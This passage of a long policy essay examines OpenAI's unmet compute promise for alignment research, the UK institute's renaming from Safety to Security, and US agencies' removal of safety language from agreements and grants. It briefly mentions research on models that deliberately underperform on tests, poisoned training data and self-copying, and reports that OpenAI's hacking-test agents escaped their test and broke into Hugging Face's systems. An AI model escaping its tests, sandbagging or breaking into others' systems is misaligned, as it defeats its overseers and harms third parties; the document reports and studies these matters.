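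Five American senators then asked OpenAI, in a letter published by Senator Brian Schatz's office (2024), whether it would honour its promise of "20 percent of its computing resources" and, if not, what share it was giving to safety research. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, answered at the end of July, and BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that OpenAI would uphold the promise over multiple years. The company did not tell the senators what share safety research was receiving. On 1 August Altman posted a similar assurance, which NDTV reproduces, that OpenAI would, "as we said last july", give at least 20 percent to "safety efforts across the entire company".

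OpenAI's 2023 announcement supports the claim that the compute was never for one team alone, but it reserved the compute for aligning superintelligence. It also described the new team's work as additional to existing efforts to make ChatGPT safer and to limit misuse and bias. Under Altman's wording, all of those efforts could count towards the 20 percent, so OpenAI could record more spending on safety without running another experiment on superintelligence. Altman's post also leaves out the 2023 base for the percentage, so the 20 percent could be a much larger amount of compute, taken from a much larger total. OpenAI gave no figures that would show whether it is.

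### Later teams and a missing number

OpenAI continued alignment research after dissolving the team, but fewer of its staff worked on long-term dangers. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported the departure of nearly half the staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can match people at most tasks. OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team later in 2024. Rosie Campbell, a former member of that team, testified about its closure in May 2026 at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused OpenAI of abandoning its charitable mission. The Piedmont Exedra reports that Campbell had watched the company shift its focus from research toward products.

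Campbell spoke under oath and under her own name, so her testimony is better evidence of a general shift than an anonymous remark. It is less reliable on dates, because the newspaper has her learning at the end of 2024 that the Superalignment team would also close, when it had already closed months earlier. OpenAI's witnesses disputed the claim that the company had abandoned its safety commitments (Miller, 2026, *OpenAI trial concludes with testimony about Musk's outburst during company-wide meeting*). The jury sided with OpenAI (KTVU, 2026, *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*), and Musk said he would appeal. The verdict does not settle how many chips the Superalignment team received.

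OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025) lists the groups responsible for safety by February 2025. A preparedness team forecast catastrophic risks, and other teams researched safety and alignment. An advisory group made recommendations to the company's leaders, and a board committee could delay a release. One stated research aim was trustworthy systems that "consistently follow human intent". This is close to the Superalignment team's question but leaves out the words "much smarter than humans". The update gives no figure for computing power, which is not suspicious in itself, because OpenAI wrote it to report on promises made at international summits and the 20 percent was not one of those. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, reports that the Financial Times described the preparedness team as disbanded in July 2026, while OpenAI insists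 that it still exists.

OpenAI also changed its mission statement. In its American tax return for 2023, it said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity", and in the return for 2024 it left out "safely". This is poor evidence of a change in research, although some critics saw it as a retreat. OpenAI had long used a version without the word elsewhere, and Kwon used one in the letter to the senators, in the same sentence as a promise of "rigorous safety protocols".

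No leading AI company appears to publish a regular figure for safety spending or computing power that an outsider could check. OpenAI's closest figure came in August 2026, when it said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to existing computing use (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). The percentage is the same as in the 2023 promise, but it covers monitoring AI systems, not research on how to align future ones. Altman also testified that the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit parent, pays for research on "resilience", which The Mendocino Voice describes as ways to protect people while AI advances. A company could include either in a safety total, so a published total would mean little without a list of what it covered.

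### Empty from the start or overtaken

Perhaps OpenAI never planned to deliver, which would be decoupling of the kind Meyer and Rowan described. The lack of any agreed measure fits this reading, and so does the fact that the company restated the promise after it had closed the team. But OpenAI could have gained much of the same goodwill from a vaguer promise that committed it to less spending. Leike pointed out to Wiblin that nobody had forced the company to name a number. S&P Global considered the cost significant for a business that had lost $540 million in 2022. Sutskever also made alignment his main research focus.

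It is also possible that OpenAI meant the promise and then found more attractive uses for the chips. ChatGPT was growing, and OpenAI had a new use for computing power in research too. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's current chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), recalls that in mid-2023, around the time of the promise, a project produced the first results that made the company confident it could scale up the training of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Pachocki does not connect this with the Superalignment team's requests, but researchers who wanted to scale up such training would have competed with the team for the same chips.

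Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said that access to compute got worse after November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and then had to take him back. One said the problems had existed from the beginning. The majority account suggests a plan that went wrong, though not necessarily because of commercial demand. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, and the sources said that nobody else on the team had enough influence to win arguments about its share of compute. The team could have lost its chips for that reason even if demand from products had stayed flat.

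If Kahn's sources are right, there was a gap by early 2024 between the computing power OpenAI had promised for alignment and what the work received. OpenAI's internal records could show how this gap arose. A budget from July 2023 that reserved a set number of chip-hours for alignment would be strong evidence that the promise was sincere. If no such budget existed, the promise was probably never part of the company's planning. To help separate the other explanations, a researcher could use the log of flex requests to compare how often managers refused the Superalignment team and other research teams before and after November 2023. A general shortage would have raised refusals for every team, while a loss of influence would have raised them mainly for the Superalignment team.

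Whether OpenAI keeps its promise is a separate question, and the answer depends on its computing records up to July 2027 and on what it counts as alignment. The promise covers a share of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. The company has grown so much since then that it could still meet the literal terms in the final months with a small part of its machines.

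## The UK institute that changed its name from Safety to Security

In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, but insisted that the institute's work would stay the same. OpenAI, by contrast, had promised more research on alignment and, by most accounts, did not supply the computing power for it.

The institute began as the £100 million taskforce that Britain announced in April 2023. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces its origins to a 2023 meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled that the pace of development had surprised even them. He announced the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The taskforce had already had other names, and a committee chair complained of its "continual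 name changes" at a UK Parliament hearing.

The Bletchley summit lasted two days and cost £27.7 million, according to the *Response* (2024) to a freedom of information request by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the institute until 2026. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the summit's declaration on AI, as tomsmilton notes in *The UK's next AI bet should be AI verification*.

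Sunak gave the new institute the job of exploring every risk from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to "the most extreme risks of all". The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quoted this wording when the institute changed its name.

### Two statements in one press release

Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced the institute's new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The initials, AISI, stayed the same. In the press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, his department wrote that the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The release also quoted Kyle as saying, "The work of the AI Security Institute won't change". Both statements can be true only if the institute had not been focusing on bias before the name change.

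The government said the new name described what the institute already did. Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said in the same press release that its focus "from the start has been on security". Ten days later, Kyle told Parliament in a written statement, *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focussed on".

In a letter of the same date to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other programmes in the department dealt with bias. He also wrote that risks might come not only from people misusing AI but also "from the models themselves". An AI system that escapes its operators' control therefore remained within the institute's remit even if no criminal or foreign state was involved, though the word "security" might seem to exclude such a case.

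The institute's director later described the change differently, writing in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit" (Beaumont, 2025). Beaumont had joined only a few months earlier, so this is not a first-hand account of what happened in February. It is also compatible with Kyle's claim, because the remit could have narrowed without anyone changing projects if nobody was working on the excluded subjects.

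### Research before and after

The best evidence for Hogarth's claim comes from before the renaming, when nobody yet had to defend the new name. In autumn 2024 AISI described its research in a few lines on its website. In May 2025 it published a full agenda, and the law firm Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published* lists six areas of risk from it. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* adds that the institute was putting more emphasis on technical solutions, meaning better safeguards, alignment and control. (Control research looks for ways to supervise and restrict an AI system that may not be aligned.)

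| Research in autumn 2024 | Closest match in the May 2025 agenda |
|---|---|
| Cyber misuse | Cyber misuse |
| Chemical and biological misuse | Dual-use science |
| Autonomous capabilities | Autonomous systems |
| Effectiveness of safeguards | Better safeguards |
| Foundational safety | Alignment and control |
| Societal resilience | Societal resilience |
| No separate entry | Criminal misuse |
| No separate entry | Human influence |

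Most of the agenda continued earlier work, and the institute was already studying the security subjects at the top of the table under its old name. The 2024 description does not mention bias. It is only a few lines on a website and could easily omit smaller projects, but it suggests that bias was not a main line of research, despite what Sunak had promised.

"Human influence" covers the use of AI to manipulate, persuade or deceive people. The heading was new, but the institute had already begun to study the subject, and in September 2024 it published research on whether people want AI to behave more like a human. Beaumont reports that a study of AI persuasion with more than 76,000 participants became the institute's first paper in *Science*. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute published work on reducing sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A hostile government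 could use a persuasive chatbot, but sycophancy is hard to describe as a threat to national security. The sycophancy project therefore suggests that the new name did not strictly determine what people studied.

Ministers' accounts of the institute changed more than its research did. In October 2025, Lloyd told Parliament that the most serious risks the institute studied included cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems (*AI Security Institute*, 2025). Lloyd did not list the two social subjects in the institute's agenda, though it was still working on both.

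The other 2025 work that Beaumont highlighted included a benchmark for early signs that AI systems can copy themselves, attempts to detect models that deliberately do badly on tests, and a study with Anthropic of how small amounts of corrupted training data can give a model hidden weaknesses. Much of this work would have suited an institute with either name. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes all the institute's evaluations since November 2023 as covering "national security and public safety". But the report appeared ten months after the renaming, so it may describe old tests in the new vocabulary.

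Outsiders can't tell from headings and selected achievements how the institute divides its staff time, and secrecy prevents them from doing a blind reading of all its projects. The AI Security Institute says in its agenda that it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and objectives because the work is sensitive. If security work is more likely to stay secret, a count of published papers will understate any shift towards it.

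### A new team for criminal misuse

The press release announced one clear addition, a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the British interior ministry. One of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The Independent noted that crime was already part of the institute's remit, but a separate team gives a subject its own staff and a manager who can ask for more.

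The institute was still building the team in July, nearly five months after the announcement. UKTN's *AI Security Institute targets cybercrime in hiring push* (2025) reported that month that it was advertising for someone to lead this work and for an engineer to study how AI agents could help criminals. The planned work included risk modelling, technical research and possible interventions. The AI Security Institute's *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?* gives the examples of cybercrime, impersonation scams and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information.

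New staff posts are better evidence of redirection than a new heading, but Kyle announced the team and the name on the same day, and he could have created the team without changing the name. The team also probably remained a small part of the institute. In mid-2026, the AI Security Institute gave seven examples of its research areas, which included alignment, control and human influence but not criminal misuse.

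The same account puts the institute's funding at £66 million a year and its technical staff at more than 100. These totals show that the institute remained large after the renaming, but not whether staff moved from one subject to another. The choice of leaders is a little more informative. Beaumont had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, which suggests a focus on security. But the chief scientist and the research director had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford, so they probably know the alignment literature well.

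### Three grant programmes

The institute also pays for research elsewhere, and its three main programmes differ in how long before or after the renaming they began.

| Programme | First public sign | Size | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic safety grants | May 2024 | 20 grants of up to £200,000 | Effects of AI on infrastructure, work and society |
| Challenge Fund | March 2025 | – | Safeguards, control, alignment, resilience |
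| Alignment Project | July 2025 | £27 million for 60 projects | Alignment and control |

Officials planned the systemic grants well before the name changed. They announced the programme at the Seoul summit, and that October Clark (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, described it to Parliament as one of the government's ways of supporting AI research. But the institute named the winners after it became the AI Security Institute. Its *Strengthening AI Resilience* reports that more than 300 organisations and teams applied, outside reviewers shortlisted 82 applications, an expert panel assessed them, and the institute made the final choice.

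This gave the institute a chance to drop social research from a programme it had inherited, but it did not. The winners included projects on risk training for union workers, disinformation during public disorder, and AI models that threaten people's privacy by working out where a photograph was taken. None of the 20 titles mentions bias or discrimination, although projects on courts and healthcare may well deal with them. The full list of 82 proposals would show whether the institute rejected good ones on bias or received hardly any.

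The Challenge Fund opened in March 2025, weeks after the renaming. Research funds usually take longer than that to design, so officials had probably begun work on it under the old name. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* quotes Hogarth, the institute's chair, calling alignment and human oversight two of the "key open questions in technical AI safety". He was evidently still comfortable using the word "safety" after the name change.

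The Alignment Project came last. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced it on 30 July 2025, with more than £15 million from a group of public bodies, companies and charities. The project offered researchers up to £1 million each, and Amazon's cloud business contributed up to £5 million in computing credits. In February 2026 the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* put the total at £27 million and reported the first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries. That total is slightly less than the Bletchley summit cost, and averages about £450,000 per project, more than twice the largest systemic grant.

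The published documents don't show whether officials had conceived the Alignment Project, the institute's new fund, before the renaming in February, but the fund went ahead afterwards. techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) presents alignment and control as one of the agenda's three main priorities, so the institute had made the subject a priority by early May.

### Why alignment funding grew

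The simplest reason for the growth is probably that the institute's scientists thought the problem was getting more urgent. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, said at the launch that progress was too slow compared with the pace of AI development. The institute would have had this reason to pay for alignment research under either name.

Officials could also describe the research in terms that suited a government preoccupied with growth. At the launch they wrote that solving alignment would remove one of the largest barriers to AI adoption, a lack of trust. Kyle also connected alignment to national security and said it had been at the heart of the institute's work "since day one". Nanotechnology had survived in a similar way, with new justifications for much the same research.

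The total rose by about £12 million between July 2025 and February 2026, but much of that did not come from British taxpayers. OpenAI alone supplied £5.6 million, and Microsoft and others also contributed, though the government did not publish a breakdown. The increase is therefore poor evidence of how much ministers were willing to spend on alignment, and it cannot show that the word "security" brought in public money.

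It is unclear whether the grants changed anyone's research. The fund was open to cognitive scientists and others outside computer science, and one of its backers, Schmidt Sciences, hoped to attract people from other fields. But Myers's findings on targeted calls for medical research suggest that the fund may mostly have attracted people who already worked on alignment.

The growth may not last. In February 2026 the government promised a second round of grants that summer. By August, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said applications were closed and a similar programme was "unlikely" in 2026. The institute did expect to run other academic grants.

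### What critics thought was lost

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told The Independent that the government had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias. He pointed to scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and doubted that anyone else in government had a plan to address such risks. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics. Thian's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* also treats the change as a real move away from reliable and ethical AI.

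The scandals show that bias causes serious harm, and Sunak's promise shows that the institute was once supposed to study it. Neither critic named a team that closed or a project that stopped, so they gave better evidence that the institute dropped a commitment than that it dropped any research. If the institute had done little work on bias, its earlier remit was partly a case of decoupling, in which stated aims don't match actual work, and the press release removed the mismatch by withdrawing the promise.

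Kyle answered that his department already supported solutions to bias through its Fairness Innovation Challenge and promoted responsible adoption through its work on AI assurance. But the institute can test leading models before companies release them, and Kyle did not claim that either programme could. So the British government may now fail to examine a bias problem that appears only in an unreleased model, even if other officials take bias seriously.

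Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an American research group, was more worried about the new work the institute might take on than about the work it might drop. The press release had announced closer work with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory. Khlaaf warned that superficial checks "under the banner of security" could help companies sell unsafe systems for military use, and argued that evaluators should be independent of industry. Her concern about independence is reasonable, since several funders of the Alignment Project build the models that the institute tests. However, the project's grants pay for outside research and are not evidence that the tests have become less strict.

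A later example of social harm shows how little the institute could do in any case. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records the MP Anneliese Dodds telling ministers that the institute's testing had not prevented Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing over 3 million sexualised images. Dodds used the case to argue for a review of Britain's voluntary approach to AI testing. The new name does not explain this failure, because the institute's work on crime covers some sexualised images. A voluntary system also lets developers refuse testing. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a September 2026 report in the Financial Times that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from the institute.

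### The institute in late 2026

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, moved the institute from the science department to the Cabinet Office, at the centre of government, according to the UK government's *Machinery of government changes fact sheet*.

In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute, to pay for testing, research and technical standards. That is nearly twice the institute's annual budget of £66 million, but if spread over four years, for example, it would add only £30 million a year. The Treasury listed the money under the heading "AI Security", alongside larger sums for biological threats and several sums for cyber defence.

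Cyber attacks and autonomous systems were still central to the institute's work. In August it was recruiting a manager to cover both (AI Security Institute, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*). On 30 November it published its directors' *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and may not be adequate for much more capable systems (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). They also warned that AI systems able to improve themselves without human involvement had come much closer in recent months.

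Burnham had asked for the letter to be published, and on the same day called for an international agreement on "AI safety". The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) adds that the institute would publish proposed international standards and offer its expertise to other countries. Officials had never entirely stopped using the word "safety". In July, DSIT (2026) had described the institute's subject as "AI safety and security research" in its annual report.

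### Description, redirection or protection

The new name was a fairly accurate relabelling of most of the institute's work. The institute was studying cyber attacks, weapons and autonomous systems before the name changed in February 2025, and it continued afterwards. "Security" describes the first two better than "safety" does, but it describes work on alignment and sycophancy less well. Officials began using "AI safety" in speeches again in 2026 without renaming the institute, so the two words evidently do not mark a firm boundary between kinds of research.

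The institute also redirected some of its work towards criminal misuse, and possibly towards research it does not publish. It put more emphasis on alignment too, but the word "security" is unlikely to have caused this.

The new name may also have protected the institute politically. Quinn saw it as following the change in Washington, where President Trump had just revoked his predecessor's order on AI risks. In the week of the renaming, Britain and the United States had both refused to sign an international agreement on AI at a summit in Paris, and the American institute dropped "safety" from its name a few months later. The phrase about freedom of speech also makes more sense as reassurance to critics of AI safety than as a change in the institute's work, since its 2024 description listed no work on speech. But Kyle never publicly gave political protection as a reason, and the institute's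 survival does not show that it was in danger under the old name.

The government explicitly excluded bias from the institute's remit, which probably constrains research more than the new name does. Staff and applicants learn from the exclusion which projects are not worth proposing, and when nobody proposes a project, critics have no closed team or cancelled grant to point to.

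## US agencies that removed safety language from agreements and grants

The effect of the change in wording is much harder to isolate in the United States than in Britain, because the American government was also dismissing staff and cancelling grants at the time. Britain's institute stayed large and well funded after changing its name.

One of the earliest changes was to a contract used by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards. NIST has housed the government's AI Safety Institute since late 2023 and set up a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations to help it develop tests and guidelines. Each member signs the contract, a cooperative research agreement that sets out the work NIST expects, so its wording is closer to research practice than a minister's speech is.

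In March 2025 Will Knight reported in WIRED that NIST had sent members a new version of their agreement. It left out "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", which the December 2023 version had listed among the skills NIST wanted from members, and gave priority to "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness". The old version had also encouraged technical work on models that discriminate by gender, race, age or wealth. NIST dropped the references to authenticating content and labelling synthetic material, and asked one working group for testing tools that would strengthen America's global position in AI.

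NIST did not change all its language at once. Its public page on the consortium, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*, was updated on 14 March 2025, the day WIRED published its report. The page still describes the consortium as "laying the foundation for AI safety across the world" and lists tools for authenticating digital content among its nine areas of work. Dating the change from the website would therefore put it too late.

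*Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* (Whitford, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the directive against ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their partners. It may not have changed any consortium projects, because there may have been few to change. When NIST next made news about the consortium, in May 2026, FedScoop observed that it had been unclear what the group was doing. NIST expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August.

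### New names for the institute and the consortium

On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that officials had used censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security".

The tasks listed below that complaint departed much less from the institute's earlier work. The centre would make voluntary agreements with AI developers and test their models for risks such as cyber attacks and biological and chemical weapons. The institute had already signed such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, which gave it access to their major new models before and after release, according to ANSI's *AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). Late that year it joined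 its British counterpart in testing one model from each company, mainly for biological, cyber and software abilities. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the change as the continuation of the institute's "core mission under a new name".

Lutnick gave the centre a more national purpose by telling it to assess AI systems from rival countries, including any hidden malicious behaviour, and to resist "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. In September 2025 the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which covered their security and how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives. The evaluation looks like redirected research, though the centre might well have tested DeepSeek even with "safety" still in its name, because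 the company had startled the American industry that January with a cheap and capable model.

The best-documented continuity is in a single project. Scale AI announced a joint research agreement with the institute in February 2025, when the institute still had its original name. The first result appeared in October 2026, after the institute had been renamed twice. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that they usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. A Scale executive said the company had asked the government which area of national security to start with, and the government chose chemistry. Chemical risks were on Lutnick's list, and they would have suited a safety institute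 equally well.

The consortium kept its old name for almost another year. On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed it the NIST AI Consortium, invited new members and announced six task groups. In the table, "earlier list" means the nine areas of work on the March 2025 page.

| Task group | Work | Link to earlier activity |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and validation "zero drafts" | Early drafts of standards for checking that a system meets its requirements | Earlier list included guidelines to support industry standards |
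| Annotation for risks and validity | Tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI | Supports ARIA, a separate NIST programme |
| Evaluation and measurement methods | Finding gaps in the science of evaluation | Earlier list included benchmarks, especially for harmful abilities |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, flawed reasoning, attacks | Partly overlaps with earlier items on privacy and adversarial testing |
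| Documentation cards | Templates for describing datasets, models and tests | No close match |
| Chemical and biological security | Sharing methods of measurement and evaluation | NIST calls it a restart of an earlier group |

Only the chemical and biological group is a declared continuation. The others match earlier work in subject, which doesn't show that the same people continued the same work. NIST's own accounts differ slightly. It promised in the announcement that "some" of the previous work would continue, and two months later it wrote "much" in its *AI Consortium FAQs*.

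The fourth group has "bias" in its name, but NIST's description of the work doesn't mention discrimination. The goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence, and the name came from an existing programme at IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The group also studies misinformation. In its AI plan of July 2025, the administration had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from a different document, the agency's guide to managing AI risks, Brookings reports. Anyone who judged the group by searching for the disfavoured words would wrongly count it as research on discrimination and as defiance of the plan.

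NIST also controls what members say. Under the amended agreement, they may describe their role only in a set statement about measurements that promote "innovative and secure" AI, and they must send any opinion article to the agency for clearance. A company that works on fairness within the consortium cannot say so in that statement, which makes members' public statements almost worthless as evidence of what they study.

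### Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents. The order changes little besides the wording. It defines the new term as whatever the law already calls artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*.

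Agencies reacted within days. By the day after the order, NIST had retitled its artificial intelligence web page, which it has had since 2017, *Super intelligence*. The testing centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Dinner (2026) reports in *'We are getting a lot of pressure from the administrator himself'* that senior NASA officials pushed staff to speed up changes to communications and digital systems, which worried some employees.

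Giella notes that the Department of Energy announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence", but half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science still had "AI" in their titles. Scientists had presumably written those proposals earlier. In November NIST invited comments on its draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). "Uplift" is the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know, which the chemistry questions from Scale were also meant to measure.

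So far this is purely a change of label, though two months is too short to see an effect on research. It could also mislead later investigators, because counts of federal documents about "artificial intelligence" will show a sharp fall in the last quarter of 2026, when the government was as occupied with the subject as ever.

### Fewer staff and fewer published results

Staff changes began before most of the changes in language. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced her departure in early February 2025. Two weeks later, *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* (Meyer, 2025) relayed reports that the administration was about to fire up to 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The reported plan targeted probationary employees, who made up most of the institute's staff. The institute survived, but members of the consortium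 received their new agreement within weeks of reports that the staff they worked with might soon be gone.

The centre hired a director in April 2026 and fired that person within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has filled in since. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would move to the White House because of poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Critics feared political interference with the centre's findings, while others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more money.

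The centre has also become harder to study. *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a June instruction to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do. In August, the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing new models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The White House later refused to give key documents about the framework to a non-profit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

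NIST still publishes on methods, as the November draft shows, but it no longer publishes findings on particular models. The centre takes part in testing models before release, but outsiders cannot tell whether it is running more evaluations than in 2024 or fewer. The end of published findings is hard to attribute to the loss of the word "safety", because it came a year after that change, and the centre published its DeepSeek evaluation in between.

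### The National Science Foundation adds one word and screens for others

The NSF, which pays for much of America's academic computer science, had earlier moved towards safety language. In 2023 it ran a $20 million programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, in partnership with Open Philanthropy and the related foundation Good Ventures. Applicants had to show how they would make a whole system safe, including in unfamiliar conditions. The NSF excluded projects that would improve safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary tasks. Ren and colleagues later tried to draw the same distinction between safety benchmarks and measures of general ability.

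The programme made its first awards, of about $11 million, that autumn. It surely paid for some research that would not otherwise have been funded. It is less clear whether it drew researchers from other subjects. If researchers responded as the medical scientists Myers studied did, most applicants were already working close to the topic.

In early 2025 the NSF began checking its grants against President Trump's orders on diversity, equity and inclusion. The Washington Post reported in February that staff were searching for a long list of terms, including "women", "trauma" and several forms of "bias". In machine learning, "bias" can also mean a number inside a neural network or an estimate's tendency to miss in the same direction, neither of which has anything to do with diversity.

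Republican staff working for Senator Ted Cruz had compiled a separate list of 3,483 NSF grants, worth more than $2 billion, that they considered to be promoting diversity or "neo-Marxist" ideas. ProPublica looked at some of them and found a study of how mint plants evolve. The staff had apparently flagged it because of the words "diversify", about plants, and "female", about a young scientist the grant would support.

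Diversity language appears across the sciences because the NSF asked for it. Its reviewers score each proposal's "broader impacts" as well as the research itself, and for years applicants commonly responded with plans to recruit women or minority students. A physicist can delete those plans without changing the experiment, but the recruitment may then not happen.

In April 2025 the NSF began terminating grants that it said no longer matched its priorities, and it named work on diversity and misinformation as examples. By that summer it had ended more than 1,500. The education directorate lost more than any other part of the agency, so the total is weak evidence of how the cuts affected AI research. Courts later ordered the agency to restore some grants, including many at the University of California.

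The AI grants among them covered different kinds of work. Work on keeping a learning system reliable was not an obvious target, because reviewers were not looking for words like "safety". Research on discriminatory algorithms was at much greater risk, as was research on AI-generated falsehoods, which the new priorities excluded almost by name. A third kind of grant paid for teaching AI to groups with few computer scientists. Most databases would count it as an AI grant, but losing it removes a course or a summer school and does not change which questions researchers study.

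The federal government called for investment in the technical subjects of interpretability, control and robustness in the same AI plan in which it told NIST to drop "misinformation". Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety, the government was cutting one part of the field and promoting another, but it did not call either part "AI safety".

### Rewritten proposals and abandoned ones

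When a government screens for certain words, the obvious response for researchers is to use different ones. The most useful figures on this come from an earlier dispute, in 2003, when members of Congress questioned a group of NIH grants, many on sexual behaviour and drug use, after a conservative lobby group circulated a list. The sociologist Joanna Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists involved and surveyed 82, and published the results in 2008 as *The Chilling Effect*.

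About half of those surveyed said they now removed potentially controversial words from their proposals. About a quarter had dropped entire topics from their research. Four had moved to more secure jobs, some outside universities.

The threat to the grants was real, since a motion in the House to cancel several of them had failed by only two votes. The NIH defended the grants and none of the scientists lost funding, yet a quarter of them gave up a topic. That makes this case better evidence for an effect of hostile language than anything from 2025. However, the scientists described their own behaviour, and they had been singled out by name, so people who had only read about the dispute may have reacted less.

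Rewording was twice as common as abandonment in Kempner's survey, but counting words in proposals would show the same decline for both. Specialists could distinguish them through a blind comparison of each scientist's new proposal with the previous one. Suppose a study of whether a hiring algorithm disadvantages women becomes a study of its "error rates across user groups". The study has changed little if those groups still include women, but the scientist has abandoned the original question if they are now users of different web browsers.

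This comparison misses people who never submit a second proposal. Counting them requires tracking them by name through their later papers and jobs, and even then some will have left for other reasons, such as pay. Tracking also takes time, because a scientist with a year of funding left may keep publishing on a subject she has already decided to give up. Papers from 2026 will therefore understate any retreat that began in 2025.

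### Words backed by dismissals

NSF officials used certain terms to find grants and then cancelled some of those grants. If research on algorithmic discrimination shrinks, the loss of funding is enough to explain it, without assuming that the language persuaded anyone.

The effects of words and money shouldn't be treated as separate here, because each made the other more effective. A list of disfavoured terms frightens people because others have lost grants over it. If the agency had never cancelled anything, people might not have taken the same list seriously. Applicants would also have learned much less from the cancellations if nobody had known which words to avoid.

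The effect of the wording in NIST's agreement is hard to isolate, even though the new text cancelled no one's funding. Members signed it, or declined to, while the agency was reportedly preparing mass dismissals and the consortium was doing little. If a university's fairness researchers then stopped taking part, they could have been responding to the wording, the loss of their contacts at NIST, or the lack of meetings.

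Unlike the other changes, the order on Super Intelligence does not change the legal definition or cut anyone's funding. It is also the least likely to affect research, because it does not name any subject for scientists to stop studying.

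## AI companies after the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped from the test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Over the next five months, OpenAI twice stopped some of its training and published new safety procedures. It had stated in advance what it would do if one of its models became dangerous, so outsiders can compare its conduct with that promise. However, any company might have tightened its rules after such an event, whatever it had said about safety before.

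Most entries in the last column of the table rest on the companies' own accounts.

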